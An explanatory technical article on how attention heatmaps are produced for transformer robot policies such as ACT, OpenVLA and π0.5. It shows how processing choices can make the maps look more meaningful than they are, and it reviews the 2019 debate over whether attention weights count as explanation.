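# Attention maps for transformer-based robot policies: how they are made and what they show

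## How a transformer policy turns camera images into actions

A robot policy is a learned function that maps a robot's observations to its next actions. The observations are camera images, often with an instruction in words and proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. Many current policies are transformers, the kind of neural network used in large language models. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors, and at every stage it computes weights that set how much each vector draws on each of the others. Some of the vectors represent patches of a camera image, so a researcher can overlay their weights on the image as a heatmap. This heatmap is called an attention map, and papers and software tools often present it as a picture of what the robot "looks at" when it chooses an action.

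How well that description fits depends on what the weights are and where they occur in the computation. This varies between policies, partly because some are small networks that learn one task from scratch, while others start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. Policies of the second kind take images and an instruction and output robot actions, and are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

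### From a camera frame to tokens

OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters, turns pixels into vectors in a common way. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the model takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes its patches through two pretrained vision networks, SigLIP and DINOv2. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) specifies that each network outputs 256 vectors. This corresponds to a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The model joins the two vectors for each patch end to end, and a small network called the projector maps the combined vector into the space in which the language model represents words. The patch is now an image token, which the language model processes with the same operations it uses for words.

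ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) has a different front end, a convolutional network called ResNet-18. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) designed the policy for a pair of inexpensive arms with four cameras in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. The network shrinks each 480-by-640-pixel frame to a 15-by-20 grid with 512 numbers per cell, and the policy adds a code for each cell's position. Each cell becomes one token, so there are 300 image tokens per camera and 1,200 in all. An attention map cannot be finer than this grid. Each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, so a thin cable tie shares its tokens with the table behind it.

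The word "token" has a broader meaning in robotics than in language modelling. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any slot in the sequence, whether it holds a word, an image patch or a robot action.

### Attention, heads and layers

The operation that moves information between tokens comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. The network multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the token that receives information. The key and the value belong to a token that supplies it. The match between a query and a key sets how much of the corresponding value passes across. For a whole sequence at once, the output is

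softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the length of a query or key vector. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing by √d keeps these scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, so that every row becomes a set of positive numbers adding up to 1. Those numbers are the attention weights.

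Suppose one query has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 against three image tokens. The attention weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the token with that query receives the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The weights always add up to 1, even if none of the three patches matters to the task. Each image token's contribution also depends on its value vector, so a token with a large weight can still contribute little.

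A transformer runs several such operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads, and so does ACT. A layer consists of the heads followed by a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately, and the model stacks many layers. A residual connection adds each step's input to its output, so a token's vector accumulates content as it moves up the stack, and information can pass through a layer whose attention ignores it. This accumulation makes heatmaps harder to interpret. Deep in the network, the token at the position of a cup still carries some information about the cup, but it may also carry information that earlier layers brought in from the rest of the scene, and an attention weight on that token applies to the whole mixture.

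In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, as when a decoder generating outputs attends to an encoder's representation of the inputs. A mask can prevent some tokens from attending to others. The causal mask in language models, for instance, lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

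An attention map for a robot policy usually shows the attention weights of an action query, a token position from which the policy computes an action. The map places the query's weight for each image token at that token's position on the image grid. Each head in each layer produces its own map, so software must select one or average several to draw a single overlay on the camera frame.

### ACT: a hundred actions in one pass

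ACT has about 80 million parameters and takes no instruction, because its users train a separate copy for each task. It remains a common starting point. Hugging Face's LeRobot documentation page *ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers)* recommends it as the first model for beginners, and *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares it with far larger policies on a low-cost arm.

The encoder receives 1,202 tokens: the 1,200 image tokens, one token for the joint positions and one for a "style variable". The style variable captures differences between human demonstrations during training and is set to zero at run time. Self-attention in the encoder mixes information from all the tokens. The decoder starts from ACT's action queries, which are fixed position codes, one for each future time step. The queries attend to one another and, through cross-attention, to all 1,202 encoder outputs. A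 small final network turns each query's vector into 14 target joint positions, seven per arm. Zhao and colleagues set the length of this sequence of actions, called a "chunk", at 100.

With the listed seven decoder layers and eight heads, a single pass produces 5,600 sets of cross-attention weights. All of them are over encoder outputs, so a cell in the top camera's image may be bright because of information the encoder brought in from a wrist camera or the joint readings.

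The robot runs at 50 actions per second, so a chunk covers two seconds. If the robot executes the whole chunk, its last movements are based on a frame that is almost two seconds old. Zhao and colleagues also describe an alternative, temporal ensembling, in which the policy runs at every time step and the robot executes a weighted average of the predictions for that moment from the current and earlier chunks. The weights are exp(−m·i), where i = 0 marks the oldest prediction and m is a constant. With a positive m, the prediction from the newest frame gets the least weight, so a heatmap over the current frame covers only the prediction that contributes least to the movement on screen.

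### OpenVLA: one action token after another

OpenVLA treats an action as a short piece of text. Each action has seven dimensions, which describe the change in the gripper's pose and how open the gripper is. For each dimension, the designers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 bins and assigned the bins to the 256 least used entries in the vocabulary of its language model, Llama 2. The model outputs the seven numbers one at a time, like the words of a sentence. For each action, its input is one camera image and an instruction, with no earlier frames, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes. The base model also receives no proprioception.

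The action query is the last position in the sequence at each step. For the first number, this is the end of the prompt, and for each later number, it is the action token the model has just produced. The query can attend to all the image tokens, the prompt and the earlier action tokens. One frame therefore gives seven sets of maps, one for each number. Each query's attention weights sum to 1 across all these tokens, so the image tokens get only part of the total.

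The image tokens come before the instruction, so the causal mask prevents them from attending to it, and for a given image their vectors are the same whatever the instruction is. The prompt tokens come later and can attend to the image, so their vectors may already hold visual information when an action query attends to them. A map of the query's weights on image tokens does not show the information that arrives this way.

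### π0.5: a vision-language model and an action expert

π0.5 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe two transformers of 18 layers each that run in parallel: a vision-language model with two billion parameters, which starts from the pretrained model PaliGemma, and a smaller "action expert" with 300 million. The vision-language model handles the image tokens, the text and the proprioception, which enters as text tokens. (Not every version of the model has this last input. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, analyse a configuration that leaves proprioception out of the prompt.) Attention among these tokens runs in both directions, so an image token in π0.5, unlike one in OpenVLA, can take in the instruction.

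The action queries are 50 tokens in the action expert, one for each action in the coming chunk. At each layer they attend to the image, text and proprioception tokens and to one another. This is self-attention over one long sequence, but a mask stops tokens in the vision-language model from attending to the action queries, so information flows only from the vision-language model to the queries, much as in cross-attention.

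The expert produces its actions by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method that generates images. The 50 slots start as random noise. At each of ten denoising steps, the expert predicts the direction in which to move all of them, and the policy adds a tenth of that movement. After the last step, the noise has become a sequence of actions. The earlier π0 paper by Black and colleagues explains that the policy can compute the keys and values of the observation once and reuse them at every step. The image tokens therefore stay the same while the queries change, so heatmaps from the first and last steps can differ for the same image. Anyone who draws a heatmap has to pick a step or average over the steps.

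Before the first denoising step, the full system turns a command such as "put away the dishes" into a subtask in words, for example "pick up the plate". The action expert then works from the subtask instead of the command. An attention map made from the action queries therefore leaves out the attention involved in choosing the plate, which belongs to the earlier stage.

### Three questions about a heatmap

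If a robot is told to put a moka pot on a stove and the attention map is brightest over the pot, a viewer might want to know any of three things.

- **Where did the information come from?** Attention weights bear on this directly, though mixed tokens and indirect routes blur the answer.
- **Did the action depend on it?** The question is whether the arm would have moved differently if the pot had looked different or had been hidden. If the pot stood in the same spot in every training demonstration, the policy could give its token a large weight and still make the same movement without it.
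- **How did the policy use it to decide?** The pot's patches could serve to identify the object, to measure its distance from the gripper or to register how far the task has got. An attention weight is a single number for an amount and is silent on all of this.

The standard vocabulary for judging such explanations comes from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, as a map that highlights the moka pot would convince anyone who knows the task. It is faithful if it matches what the model actually used to produce its output. Their example is an invented system whose heatmap highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. This heatmap would help people make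 better decisions, because it looks sensible only when the answer is right, but it reveals nothing about the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be evaluated without human judgement. They also want it measured by degree, because any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs.

Heatmaps also rest on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe but do not endorse. This assumption suits robot manipulation poorly because a grasp depends on where the gripper is relative to the object, and neither the gripper's patches nor the object's patches contain that relation on their own.

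Finding out whether a policy depends on part of an image requires an intervention, such as a masking test, which hides chosen regions and measures how much the action or the success rate changes. If a heatmap is faithful, hiding its bright regions should change the policy's behaviour, and hiding its dark regions should not. The result also depends on what fills the hidden regions. Shi and colleagues use background colour, black and a coarse mosaic, and point out that a black patch removes an object's texture but can leave its silhouette.

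Attention knockout cuts a connection inside the network without changing the image. The experimenter adds −∞ to selected scores before the softmax, which sets those attention weights to zero and redistributes their share among the rest. Shi and colleagues use this to stop action queries from attending to any image token in one layer, a few neighbouring layers or all layers. They block multiple layers because residual connections can carry information around a single blocked layer. They say the method tests whether a pathway is necessary under that particular intervention, not whether it is sufficient.

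Much of this testing takes place in LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). A simulator can supply the exact outline of every object, which makes it easy to mask an object or measure how much attention falls on it. Experiments on VLAs typically use four suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must pick the right one of two identical bowls by its location. In LIBERO-Object, each task involves a different object. LIBERO-10, which the original paper calls LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks, most of them with two subgoals. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their arrangement fixed and varies only the goal, so at the start of an episode only the instruction distinguishes one task from another.

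## The ACT overlay tool: from attention weights to a heatmap on the frame

Ville Kuosmanen's open-source package *Physical AI Interpretability* draws attention maps for ACT policies in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library. Its README shows heatmaps over camera images of a robot picking up coffee capsules. The tool wraps a trained policy. Each time the policy selects an action, the wrapper returns the action and one attention map per camera, and a second function overlays each map on its frame. The package works only with ACT, though Kuosmanen would like to add π0 and SmolVLA, a small open VLA.

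Users can run the wrapper on a robot in place of the ordinary policy, or work without a robot by using a script that feeds episodes from an existing dataset to the policy and captures the attention maps. Kuosmanen recommends the script as the easiest way to start. But in a dataset of human demonstrations, the arm follows a path that a person chose, and the policy's predictions don't move it. The maps therefore show attention in situations that a competent demonstrator reached, often in frames the policy was trained on. They leave out the awkward positions that the policy's own errors would have led to, which are the ones a person debugging a failure most wants to see.

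### From 602 weights to a picture

ACT turns each camera frame into 300 image tokens and adds two more tokens for the joint readings and the style variable. With two cameras, the total is 2 + 2 × 300 = 602 tokens, according to Kuosmanen's README. Each action query therefore has 602 attention weights in each head, which add up to 1. If the query attended equally to every token, each weight would be about 0.0017.

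A single pass of the policy produces many such sets of weights, but the heatmap can show only one number per patch, so the tool first reduces them to one set.

The attention weights may already be averaged across heads before an overlay tool receives them. *How do I obtain multiple heads via `multi_head_attention_forward` when using `nn.TransformerEncoder`?*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning library PyTorch, quotes a library function that returns only this average. A tool that reads this output can't recover the separate heads, and the thread's answer is to edit the line that does the averaging. If one of ACT's eight heads gives the patch at the gripper tip a weight of 0.40 and the other seven each give it 0.01, the average is 0.059. The patch would have the same colour if all eight heads gave it 0.059, so the heatmap can't show whether one head specialises in the gripper.

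ACT's 100 action queries need the same treatment. The documentation for Kuosmanen's mapper, *src.attention_maps package*, lists an optional setting that selects a single query by number. Without it, one map represents the whole chunk of actions. Suppose the first 50 queries each put an attention weight of 0.10 on a coffee capsule and none on the machine, and the last 50 do the reverse. Averaging over the queries gives both places 0.05, which makes it look as if the policy divides its attention between capsule and machine at every moment, although no single query does.

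After this, 602 numbers remain. If the two extra tokens come first in the sequence, numbers 3 to 302 belong to the first camera and 303 to 602 to the second. The software splits the list accordingly and arranges each camera's 300 numbers into 15 rows of 20. The 47th weight for a camera, for instance, goes in the third row and seventh column. This corresponds to the square on the frame spanning pixels 64 to 95 from the top and 192 to 223 from the left, counting from zero.

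Next the software enlarges the grid by a factor of 32 in each direction, so that 300 numbers colour 307,200 pixels. Plain copying leaves visible squares. Most viewers prefer smooth interpolation, which turns the squares into soft blobs with curved edges, but the curves add no information. Even the squares suggest somewhat more precision than the map has, because a convolutional network computes each output cell from a region of the image larger than the cell's own square. A bright cell beside a cup may therefore partly reflect the cup.

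The last step is to blend the heatmap with the frame. Kuosmanen's tool mixes them in equal parts by default, as does *lerobot attention visualizer*, a separate package that covers SmolVLA and π0 as well as ACT. As a result, the same attention weight can look different on different objects: pure red becomes light pink over a white object and dark maroon over a black gripper. The blended image also keeps the sharp outlines of the photograph, so a viewer who sees a glow on a mug can easily think the heatmap itself traces the mug's shape. The second package also provides the raw image and the bare heatmap as separate streams, which makes this mistake easier to catch.

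The joint readings have no place in a camera image, so Kuosmanen's tool represents proprioception with a border around the frame. The border is on by default, with a width of 15. Drawn inside a 480-by-640 frame, a border 15 pixels wide covers 32,700 pixels, about 32 times the area of one image patch, even though it represents a single token. An overlay without the border would still be worse, because viewers couldn't tell a policy that relies mostly on its cameras from one that gives most of its attention to its own joint angles. The documentation lists no display setting for the style variable, the other extra token.

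### How 5% of the attention can look like 90%

The software has to rescale the attention weights before colouring a map, because the raw values are too small to show clearly. A patch with ten times the even share still has a weight of only 0.017, which would be almost invisible on a colour scale from 0 to 1. A common remedy is to divide each map by its own largest value, so that its largest weight gets the strongest colour. This makes every map readable but removes the differences in total attention between maps.

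In this invented example, a policy has a top camera and a wrist camera. Averaged over heads, 90% of one action query's attention falls on the top camera's image, 5% on the wrist camera's image and 5% on the two extra tokens. The brightest patch in each image receives a tenth of that camera's attention.

| | Top camera | Wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the query's attention | 0.90 | 0.05 |
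| Average weight per patch | 0.0030 | 0.00017 |
| Weight of the brightest patch | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| Colour value, each map divided by its own maximum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour value, both maps divided by the larger maximum | 1.00 | 0.06 |

With separate scales, the two overlays look equally vivid, and a viewer would reasonably conclude that the policy attends to the object in both views. Plotted on a common scale, the same weights leave the wrist image almost blank. But the common scale hides the pattern within the wrist image, and the policy might well need a little information from that camera during the grasp. Keeping separate scales and printing each camera's share of the total weight beside its map would show both the pattern within each image and the split between cameras.

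Some overlay code also subtracts the smallest value in the map before dividing. This is harmless when the map has a clear peak, but when attention is nearly even, it makes small differences look like a peak. For example, if all 300 weights for a camera lie between 0.0016 and 0.0018, the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so a difference of about 12% between patches fills the whole range from blue to red.

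Kuosmanen's documentation lists settings for the action query, the opacity and the border, but none for selecting a layer, separating the heads or setting the colour scale. A user who wants to know how much those choices contribute to a striking heatmap has to look at the code.

### Maps for actions the robot never takes

LeRobot's version of ACT keeps a queue of actions. The policy runs once to fill the queue and does not run again until the robot has used all the actions. With a full chunk of 100 actions, it produces one new attention map every two seconds. The separate visualizer package leaves this behavior unchanged, so its heatmap refreshes once per chunk.

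Kuosmanen wanted a smooth video, so an earlier README for *Physical AI Interpretability* includes a small change to LeRobot's code that forces the policy to run at every time step. The wrapper records the attention from each extra run, and the code discards the predicted actions. Kuosmanen points out that the extra runs therefore don't affect the robot's performance, apart from a slight delay on some hardware. The same README describes the project as an experiment with no stable interface.

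The same fact limits how well the video can explain the robot's movements. With a full queue of 100 actions, 99 of every 100 maps come from predictions that the robot discards. These maps show real attention weights and fairly represent what the network would do with each new image, but the arm is still carrying out a plan that the policy computed from an older image. To explain a movement 1.5 seconds into a chunk, one would have to go back 75 time steps to the frame the policy used and draw the map for the action query that produced that movement. If someone nudges the capsule halfway through the chunk, the heatmap in the smooth video may follow it promptly while the gripper closes on the spot where the capsule used to be.

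### A recipe that subtracts the usual pattern

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate procedure in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, a comparison of training methods. They study VLAs alongside "world-action models", policies that start from image or video generators and learn to predict future images as well as actions. Their own policies, called JAM, learn during training to predict an encoded version of the future frame instead of the frame itself. They use attention maps to show how one JAM policy differs from ImageWAM, an earlier policy with the same architecture at run time.

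These policies generate actions by flow matching, with 16 action queries and ten denoising steps. That makes 160 sets of weights for each head in each layer. Yu and colleagues average over all of them, and over the heads and the captured layers too. They then treat each camera view separately:

1. They divide the map by its sum, so that the weights in each view add up to 1.
2. They subtract the policy's average map for that view, computed from 100 reference frames across 20 LIBERO tasks, and keep only positive values.
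3. They divide by the 99th percentile and cut everything above 1 down to 1.
4. They raise the result to the power 0.6.

The scaling problem in the invented example also occurs in this published recipe, at the first step. A view with 5% of the attention and a view with 90% both end up with a total of 1, and no later step restores the difference.

The second step, subtracting the average pattern, has the largest effect on what the heatmap means. Many policies give some patches a high weight in almost every frame, whatever the task, and a map dominated by them is not very informative about the current frame. Subtracting the average is a sensible response, but the resulting map shows where attention is higher than usual, which can be far from where it is highest. Suppose the patch at the gripper has a weight of 0.060 in the current frame and 0.058 on average, while a patch on the plate has 0.012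 now and 0.002 on average. After the subtraction, the gripper has 0.002 left and the plate 0.010. If 0.010 is also the 99th percentile, the plate gets a value of 1 and the gripper 0.2, which the final step raises to 0.38. The gripper appears much dimmer than the plate even though it has five times the attention. The map also depends on which reference frames are used to compute the average.

Raising the map's values to the power of 0.6 brightens its faint parts. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.25 and 0.5 becomes 0.66, while 0 and 1 stay the same. This is an ordinary adjustment in photography, but here it can hide a larger difference between two policies while showing a smaller one. Yu and colleagues subtract one policy's finished map from the other's and show differences smaller than 0.25 in grey. A patch at 0.1 in one map and 0 in the other differs by just over 0.25 after the adjustment, so it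 is coloured. A patch at 1.0 in one map and 0.8 in the other differs by only 0.13 after the adjustment, so it is grey, although its original difference was twice as large.

In Yu and colleagues' first example, the robot has to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow and white mug on the right one. ImageWAM's map is brightest over the mug already in the gripper, and JAM's is brighter over the second mug in the instruction. Four further examples follow a similar pattern, with ImageWAM's maps emphasising the gripper and the held object and JAM's emphasising the place where the object should go, such as a rack or a microwave. JAM succeeds on 80% of the tasks in LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant of the benchmark, and ImageWAM on 65%. The maps don't establish that JAM does better because it attends to the next goal and plans ahead. The procedure removes each policy's average pattern from its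 maps, so JAM could attend to the gripper more than ImageWAM does in every frame and the comparison would not reveal it. The examples are also few, and the procedure doesn't test whether the bright patches affect the action.

Yu and colleagues do not draw the conclusion either. They write only that the maps and shares "describe where attention goes". They also report how much of the attention goes to the image, which most overlays omit. Over the 100 reference frames, the policy in the mug example gives its largest share to the text tokens. A version built on the language-and-vision model Qwen3.5-2B gives its largest share to the action tokens, and only a version built on the image encoder DINOv2 gives it to the image. A heatmap of the camera frame would not show this difference.

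### Choices that change the picture but not the policy

Someone who draws an overlay from a finished policy has to decide, among other things:

- which layer to show, or how to combine several. Besides plain averaging, there is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, and gradient weighting, which discounts weights with no local effect on the output.
- which heads and which action queries to show, and whether to average them.
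- which denoising step to show, if the policy has them, or whether to average over all of them.
- whether the cameras share a colour scale, and whether the tokens outside the image appear anywhere.
- what to subtract before scaling: nothing, the smallest value, or an average map.
- whether to leave weak attention uncoloured, and where to set the threshold.
- how to enlarge the grid, which colours to use and how opaque to make them.

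All of these decisions are legitimate, and several are unavoidable. But three options for the layer, three for the heads, two for the colour scale and two for the baseline already give 36 pictures of one policy on one frame, and a paper usually prints one of them. A researcher acting in good faith can try a few settings, stop when the map highlights the objects, and take the last setting to be the one that works. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, and this process selects for plausible ones.

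A partial safeguard is to choose the settings on one set of frames and then use them unchanged to draw the maps for every frame in another set, including frames from episodes in which the robot fails. This would prevent the person drawing the maps from choosing new settings for each image, but it would not establish that the maps are faithful.

### Clear maps and noisy maps

In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer one of the most confident recent readings of such maps. They train a VLA using a second network that predicts the consequences of actions and was itself trained on both failed and successful attempts. To show what the policy has learned, they overlay the attention from the policy's action tokens on images from two simulated benchmarks. The images come from several kitchens and a study in SimplerEnv, and from 12 tasks for a two-armed robot in RoboTwin.

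In the maps, attention is high on grippers, on the objects to be handled and on the points where they touch, and low on wall tiles, countertops and clutter. Liu and colleagues infer a "strong immunity to visual distractor noise" from this. They also observe that in two-handed tasks attention is high on both arms and the object's handles at the same time, and take this to confirm "robust task-level coordination".

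A robot is immune to distractors if it would act the same way when the distractors changed, and an attention map of one fixed scene cannot show that. Low weights on the background are compatible with immunity, but there are many background patches, and their small weights can add up. Image tokens also mix information from different parts of the image, so a token at the bowl's position may carry information about the clutter. A second bowl beside the right one would be a harder distractor than wall tiles, and in that scene high attention on "the object" could be part of the problem.

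The display also matters here. Liu and colleagues say they colour only the top 3% to 10% of the attention in one set of maps in the main text. They give no threshold for the maps from which they infer immunity. Suppose an image has 256 patches, and one patch on a bowl has a weight of 0.05. The other 255 share the remaining 0.95 equally, at about 0.0037 each. An overlay that colours the top 5% of the attention would show a single bright spot on the bowl and a clean background. The policy would appear to be concentrating on its target, although 95% of its attention to the image lies elsewhere. A map with such a threshold can correctly show where the peak is, but it can't show that the background receives little attention, because the method leaves the background uncoloured.

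Liu and colleagues report behavioural evidence about robustness that is more useful than the maps. They test the policy on the 12 RoboTwin tasks in a clean setting and in a randomised one, which varies clutter, lighting, backgrounds, object positions and the wording of instructions. The policy succeeds 85.7% of the time in the clean setting and 86.1% in the randomised one, so it copes with at least the kinds of scene change in this benchmark. The base policy, without the additional training, scores 80.1% and 80.2%. The robustness was therefore apparently present before the new method, which raises success by about six percentage points in both settings. Because the randomised setting changes many things at once, the scores do not isolate the effect of distractors.

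In June 2025, the Hugging Face user Beegbrain, inspired by Kuosmanen's work on ACT, tried to make the same kind of maps for SmolVLA, with poor results. SmolVLA has a separate action module that turns noise into actions and draws on image, text and robot-state tokens through cross-attention. Beegbrain (2025), in *Weekly Robotic June #3*, logged attention from the cross-attention layers on a handful of demonstrations from the model's pretraining data. The maps were noisy, and unlike ACT, SmolVLA did not seem to attend strongly to the image tokens. Maps from the self-attention layers were equally inconclusive.

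Beegbrain acknowledged this and asked whether others had managed to get a clearer signal, but still wrote, "I'm convinced the model is picking up on something meaningful". Beegbrain thought the problem lay in the extraction method and planned to try other techniques and processing.

That may be right. SmolVLA has to get its information about the scene from somewhere, and a raw map might miss it for several reasons. The text and state tokens may already have absorbed visual content, averaging may hide the relevant heads, or the chosen denoising step may be uninformative. The noisy map may also have been accurate, if the policy made little use of the image on those demonstrations, which came from its training data. Beegbrain's post contains no measurement that could decide between these explanations.

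The WorldGuide reading and the post together show how hard it is for an overlay to count as evidence against what people expect. People take a map that highlights the objects as evidence that the policy understands the scene, but if the objects aren't highlighted, they conclude that the visualisation needs work. A researcher who keeps adjusting the processing until the objects appear will eventually have a clear map of SmolVLA, but that map won't make it easier to tell whether the policy uses the objects. A masking test on the same frames would check this more directly.

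## The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, language researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often disagree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can leave a prediction almost unchanged. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that these experiments did not settle the question.

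### Attention compared with other measures of importance

The main model in Jain and Wallace's experiments is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer makes a prediction from the weighted sum. Jain and Wallace trained such models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a passage, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

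If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention weight with their rankings by two other measures, the gradient and the leave-one-out score. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, here with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

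On the IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37. Ignoring ties, the two measures put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On posts about hockey and baseball, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other more than either did with attention.

Noise could also explain low correlations, since a long review contains many irrelevant words whose order in any ranking is mostly arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and they don't treat gradients as the ground truth for importance. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and it should have affected simpler models as well. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with one that handles each word separately, τ on the film reviews rose to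 about 0.65. The recurrent encoder therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. Its hidden state for "waste" already contains information from the whole review when the attention layer weights it.

### Different weights, same prediction

In the better-known experiment, Jain and Wallace let the model process a text, kept the hidden states and replaced the attention weights. In one version, they shuffled the weights at random 100 times. In the other, they used an optimiser to search for weights as different as possible from the originals while limiting the change in output to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

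"Attention is not Explanation" includes the example of a negative film review that the model scored 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. The original heatmap highlighted "waste". A search for alternative attention weights found a set that highlighted "was" instead and produced the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

A hypothetical two-class model shows how this can happen. Its final layer in effect gives each hidden state a score, and its prediction depends on the weighted average of those scores.

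| Word | Score of its hidden state | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie | −4.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| was | −4.6 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| a | −4.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| waste | −4.8 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is −4.73 with the original weights and −4.57 with the alternative ones. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts these averages to probabilities of about 0.009 and 0.010 that the review is positive. The alternative weights make the heatmap highlight a different word but barely change the prediction.

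This works because the encoder has spread the negative content of "waste" to its neighbours, giving all four words similar scores. If "waste" had a score of −5.5 and the other words had 0, the same swap would raise the probability from 0.009 to 0.43. One of the exceptions that Jain and Wallace report is consistent with this. In discharge summaries that the model labelled as showing diabetes, a few words identify the condition almost by themselves, and moving the attention away from them changed the prediction.

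Jain and Wallace conclude that a heatmap highlighting "waste" is misleading, since "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the score. The experiment shows that the prediction did not depend on "waste" getting most of the weight. It doesn't show that the information came from elsewhere in the original run, where 85% of the weight in the invented example went to that word's hidden state. For a robot heatmap, the result therefore counts more against the claim that "the arm moved this way because the policy attended to the mug" than against the claim that "the policy drew information from the mug's token".

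### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace overrode the attention weights. A network learns its attention layer together with its other layers, and Jain and Wallace had changed the weights independently of those layers. They had also searched for new weights separately for each text, so there was no guarantee that any single network would compute them all. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the model has one output, so many different sets of weights can produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without it being the only one. They proposed four tests and ran them on the two-class tasks.

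Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention by training the same network with equal weights on every word. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. They dropped both datasets, because attention can hardly explain a model that does almost as well without it. On the diabetes data, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

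Next, they measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight copies of the model that differed only in their random starting values. On single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), the copies produced similar weights. On discharge summaries for patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely from copy to copy, so a search that finds different weights there is less impressive.

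For its test with frozen weights, "Attention is not not Explanation" uses a simple diagnostic network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The network's attention weights are supplied from outside, and the F1 scores in the table measure how well it could learn the task with them.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
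| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarially trained BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The BiLSTM's weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task, but this test does not show whether the BiLSTM relied on those words.

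The last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new network to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. The loss for each text was the difference between the two predictions minus λ times the divergence between the two sets of attention weights, so a larger λ pushed the attention further away. This is harder than finding new attention weights for one text at a time, but it often succeeded. On IMDB, one such network had clearly different attention and an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Attention from these networks was mostly a poor guide for the simple network, except on the anemia data. The method may be limited to classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended it to question answering and inference between sentences,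 where it failed to produce different attention.

The adversarially trained network is a different network, though, and may use different words, so its heatmap and the original's could each be faithful to its own model. The test establishes that a model's predictions don't determine its attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what people want from one. If they want a plausible account of a decision, it doesn't matter that a second account exists, but the adversarial networks are a reason for caution if they want the one faithful link between input and output. Someone who asks why a robot missed its grasp wants a faithful explanation, so the stricter standard applies to most uses of attention maps in robotics.

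### Erasing weights, and the case for other methods

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by their effect on the decision. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes.

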